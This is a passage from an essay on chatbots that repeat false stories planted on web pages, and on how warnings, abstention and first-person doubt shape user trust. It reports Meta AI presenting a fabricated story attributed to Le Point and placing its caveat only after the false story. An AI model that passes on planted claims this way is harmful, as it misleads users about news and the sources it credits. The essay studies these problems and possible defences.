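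The position of such a warning also matters. Answering another of NPR's questions, Meta AI attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. Meta AI added in the sixth paragraph of its reply that it could find no official confirmation, and repeated the caution at the end. This was an accurate "I found nothing", but it came after the false story. Morgan Wack, who studies political persuasion at the University of Zurich, told NPR that such a caveat is better than none but doubted that it excuses the rest of the reply.

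Alyukov and colleagues propose that search engines pass their warning banners on to chatbots that use their results. This would signal to a chatbot that its results were poor, even if each page looked convincing. But Google's low-quality banner had disappeared by September 2024, and Chandradevan and colleagues found that a soft warning attached to ordinary results hardly changed models' behavior. The warning would probably have to replace the results or come with an explicit instruction.

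A label can be no more reliable than the system's judgement of its sources. Guerra and colleagues point out that a planted page can look much like an honest page about a new or neglected subject, since neither has independent sources to support it. A system that rejected every claim with a single source would suppress both. It could instead state that it found only one source and name the publisher, which would be true whether the page was planted or honest.

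### How people respond to stated doubt

A warning helps only if people act on it. In *"I'm Not Sure, But…"*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, with or without replies from a fictional AI search engine. When the replies expressed doubt in the first person, as in the title, participants had less confidence in the system, agreed with it less often and answered more accurately. Accuracy seemed to improve because fewer people followed wrong replies, although some still did. Impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but…", had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

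Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues later tested other features of a reply in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), in which 308 people answered factual questions with an AI system's help. Explanations made participants rely more on the system whether it was right or wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when the reply gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

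The second result supports showing sources, but a planted page is a difficult case. Readers will become suspicious if a cited page does not support the answer, but the planted page does support it, so they have to judge whether its publisher is trustworthy. Guerra and colleagues cite research in which citations increased trust in AI-written text, and other work suggesting that people stop noticing generic warnings they see often.

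In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Steyvers and colleagues found that people who read models' usual explanations overestimated the models' accuracy. Longer explanations made people more confident without making them better at recognising right answers. When the researchers reworded the explanations to match the model's own confidence, people's estimates came closer to its real accuracy. This suggests that people can use expressions of doubt if models express more doubt about the answers they are more likely to get wrong.

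All three experiments concern doubt about an answer. Someone told that the phone number they want doesn't exist may respond differently. This reply gives them nothing to use, and they may ask another system or distrust the reply, as some library users distrust librarians.

### Whether users would leave

Wei Xing, a researcher at the University of Sheffield, made a commercial objection to Kalai and colleagues' argument in *The Conversation* in 2025. He argued that users would soon abandon ChatGPT if it answered "I don't know" to even 30% of questions. His evidence was an air-quality project in Salt Lake City, where people engaged less with displays that flagged uncertain readings. That is limited evidence that people would leave a chatbot, but the first experiment by Kim and colleagues gives his argument some support, since expressions of doubt lowered people's confidence in the system even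 as they improved their answers.

Developers have acted as if they agreed with Xing. The chatbots NewsGuard tested stopped declining its prompts within a year. But they also gained web access over that period, so a rise in use would not show which change people wanted.

The 30% is probably too high for a system that abstains well, because most everyday questions have answers and a search can find many of the answers missing from the model. If 2% of the questions people asked a chatbot had no answer, and it abstained at the same rates as the Mistral model in *Know2Guess*, it would abstain on about 5% of all questions. This assumes that everyday questions are no harder than those in the test.

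Search engines can also abstain more easily than chatbots, because people who get no AI overview still have a page of links. Google shows no overview for about half of representative searches. *Google Says Users Don't Just Want AI* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes Google's head of search, Elizabeth Reid, as saying that people "don't want purely AI, they want AI and the web". Google has an interest in that conclusion, and the report does not mention abstention. DuckDuckGo lets its users choose how often summaries appear, so it may have better evidence of how many people would accept fewer.

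About half of American adults who get news from chatbots say they have encountered information there that they believed was inaccurate, and about a third have struggled to tell what was true, according to Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026). That they still use chatbots suggests that false answers drive away few users, which weakens the commercial reason to prevent them. The survey does not show whether abstaining would drive away more. A developer could test this by giving a random share of its users a version that abstains more often, then comparing how many in each group still use the chatbot months later.
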